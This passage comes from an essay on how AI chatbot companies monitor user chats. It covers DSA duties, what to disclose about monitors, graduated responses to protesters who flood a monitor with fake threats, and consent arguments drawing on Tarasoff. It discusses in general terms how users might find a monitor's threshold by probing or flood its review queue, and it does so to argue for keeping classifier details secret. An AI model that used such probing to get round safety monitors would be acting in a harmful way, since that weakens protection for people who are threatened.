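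The designation is less helpful to users whom OpenAI has banned. Under the DSA, hosting services must give users a statement of reasons, and online platforms must let them complain internally for free and take disputes to an outside body. Search engines have none of these duties. Parts of a chatbot service where users publish things, such as shared chats or a store for customised chatbots, fit the hosting and platform categories more easily. According to OpenAI's 2025 report, which covers ChatGPT's chat interface, users can challenge "certain" decisions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the act and doesn't list them.

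Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the Digital Services Act's main categories, including hosting. If a court treated chats as hosting, users would gain a right to reasons, but the company would also have to report suspected life-threatening crimes to the authorities. Giving users more rights against monitoring might therefore also lead to more police referrals.

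The act also requires companies to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In the relevant part of its 2024 report, OpenAI described training and quality checks and said that a new classifier had scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test. It gave no error rate there, and the 42% improvement doesn't show how many people the new classifier is still wrong about.

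### Openness that doesn't help people beat the monitor

The main objection to openness about monitoring is that it could help people avoid or flood the monitor. That is a good reason to keep the detector secret, but not the rules. If a company announces that it may report credible threats of violence, a would-be attacker learns little that he couldn't have guessed. A list of phrases that score just above the alarm threshold would help him a great deal, and protesters even more.

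Counts are a harder case because their value to an organiser depends on how often they are published. With a daily total of flags, protesters could see by the next morning whether their campaign was working and compare one kind of message with another. A six-monthly total would be of little use to them. Recall, the share of misuse that monitoring catches, is sensitive for a different reason. If a company disclosed that it caught 95% of weapons requests but only 40% of frauds, fraudsters would learn that they had a good chance of escaping detection, though the public also has an interest in knowing about such a weakness.

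| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| What the monitor looks for, who may read a chat, and when the police may hear of it | Everyone |
| Flags, dismissed flags, bans, successful appeals and referrals | Everyone, as six-monthly totals |
| False positive rates | Everyone |
| Recall for each kind of misuse | Everyone in broad ranges, auditors in full |
| Review capacity and current backlog | Auditors |
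| Thresholds, trigger phrases and instructions to classifiers | Auditors, under strict security |

Warnings to individual users can also reveal roughly where the threshold is, because a patient person could send slightly different messages until the warnings stopped. The company can make this harder by waiting a random number of hours before it sends a warning about a minor violation, and by naming the rule and the conversation but not the exact sentence. But vague notices are difficult to contest. A recruiter who knows only that the problem was "cyber abuse" may never think to mention the résumés. So once someone appeals, a human reviewer should explain enough for the user to respond.

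### How to treat a suspected protester

An account with two years of ordinary use might send five violent threats on the day of an announced protest. The user is probably a protester, but the company should first judge whether the messages could be a real threat. If one of them names a person and describes a plausible plan, the company should send it to a reviewer immediately without warning the user, because a warning might prompt them to delete evidence or act sooner.

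For the rest, a warning is the sensible first step. It could tell users that their messages went to people who also review real threats, and that sending more may lead to limits on their account. It could also tell them where to object to the monitoring itself. Many participants may not have realised they were taking up a small team's time, and some will stop once they know. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* already describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension".

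The company can also ask what the user meant, but shouldn't give the answer much weight. A person with a real plan could claim to be protesting, and a frightened teenager might not reply. Asking is more useful when the user is a novelist, a researcher or someone else with an innocent explanation the reviewer hadn't considered.

If the messages continue, the next step could be a limit on how many the user can send that day, then a pause of a few days. Before a platform stops processing complaints from someone who abuses the complaints system, the DSA requires it to warn them, then consider the number of bad complaints, their share of everything the person submitted, how serious the abuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. The same test would work here because it would distinguish five fake threats among thousands of ordinary messages from 500 sent by software from an account that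 does nothing else.

Immediate mass bans would also be a mistake for practical reasons. If a company banned all 100,000 protesters in the flooding example, half of them might appeal, because they would be real people with work stored in their accounts. That is far more than the 3,600 appeals the company would get at Anthropic's rate in late 2025, when about 3.6% of banned users appealed. At five minutes each, 50,000 appeals would take all of the reviewers' time for two and a half days, and the bans would give the protesters a new grievance.

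A note that someone took part in a protest should expire, perhaps after three months, and should never count as evidence of violence. It also shouldn't make reviewers less careful, because a permanent "protester" label that lowered an account's priority would help anyone who later planned an attack avoid scrutiny. Reviewers should judge each new threat on its own merits. If they decide that an old message was a serious threat after all, they should keep it as evidence of that threat and delete the protest label.

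Finally, people who object to the monitoring need a way to complain about it. Appeals don't help users whom the company hasn't punished, and OpenAI left most of CCDH's test reports unanswered. A company could set up a separate channel for complaints about its rules, publish the most common ones every few months, and say what it changed or why it refused. It could also publish the number of users who had registered an objection. If that count reached 100,000, organisers would have visible progress that they can't get from a noise campaign, and reviews wouldn't be delayed.

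### Consent and other people's safety

Some opponents would reject even a monitor with all these safeguards. They think a private company shouldn't search people's conversations and pass some of them to the police without a warrant, even if it handles appeals well. In their view, users accepted the terms because they needed the service, and no legislature voted for the system. They are suspicious of better safeguards, such as a comments page, because these don't make the monitor legitimate and may only make people more willing to put up with it. They therefore think the right response is to stop it from working.

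The opposing view is that a person whom a user threatens to kill didn't agree to the terms either, and her safety shouldn't depend on whether the user consents to monitoring. Societies already limit much stronger promises of confidentiality. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. It is hard to argue that a chatbot company must keep such a threat confidential when a therapist has to disclose it.

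The second argument is stronger where a life is at stake, but it supports much less monitoring than companies now do. *Tarasoff* concerned a trained professional who knew the patient and a threat to a particular woman, whereas a chatbot company scans everyone. A possible murder can justify having a reviewer read a credible threat, but not searching for "illicit activity" in general or keeping a seven-year record of a flag that a reviewer quickly dismissed.

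Opponents would have a better case for jamming a monitor that went beyond such limits, particularly if the company ignored complaints and kept outsiders from checking. A company can give threats to life their own team and queue so that such disputes don't delay urgent cases.
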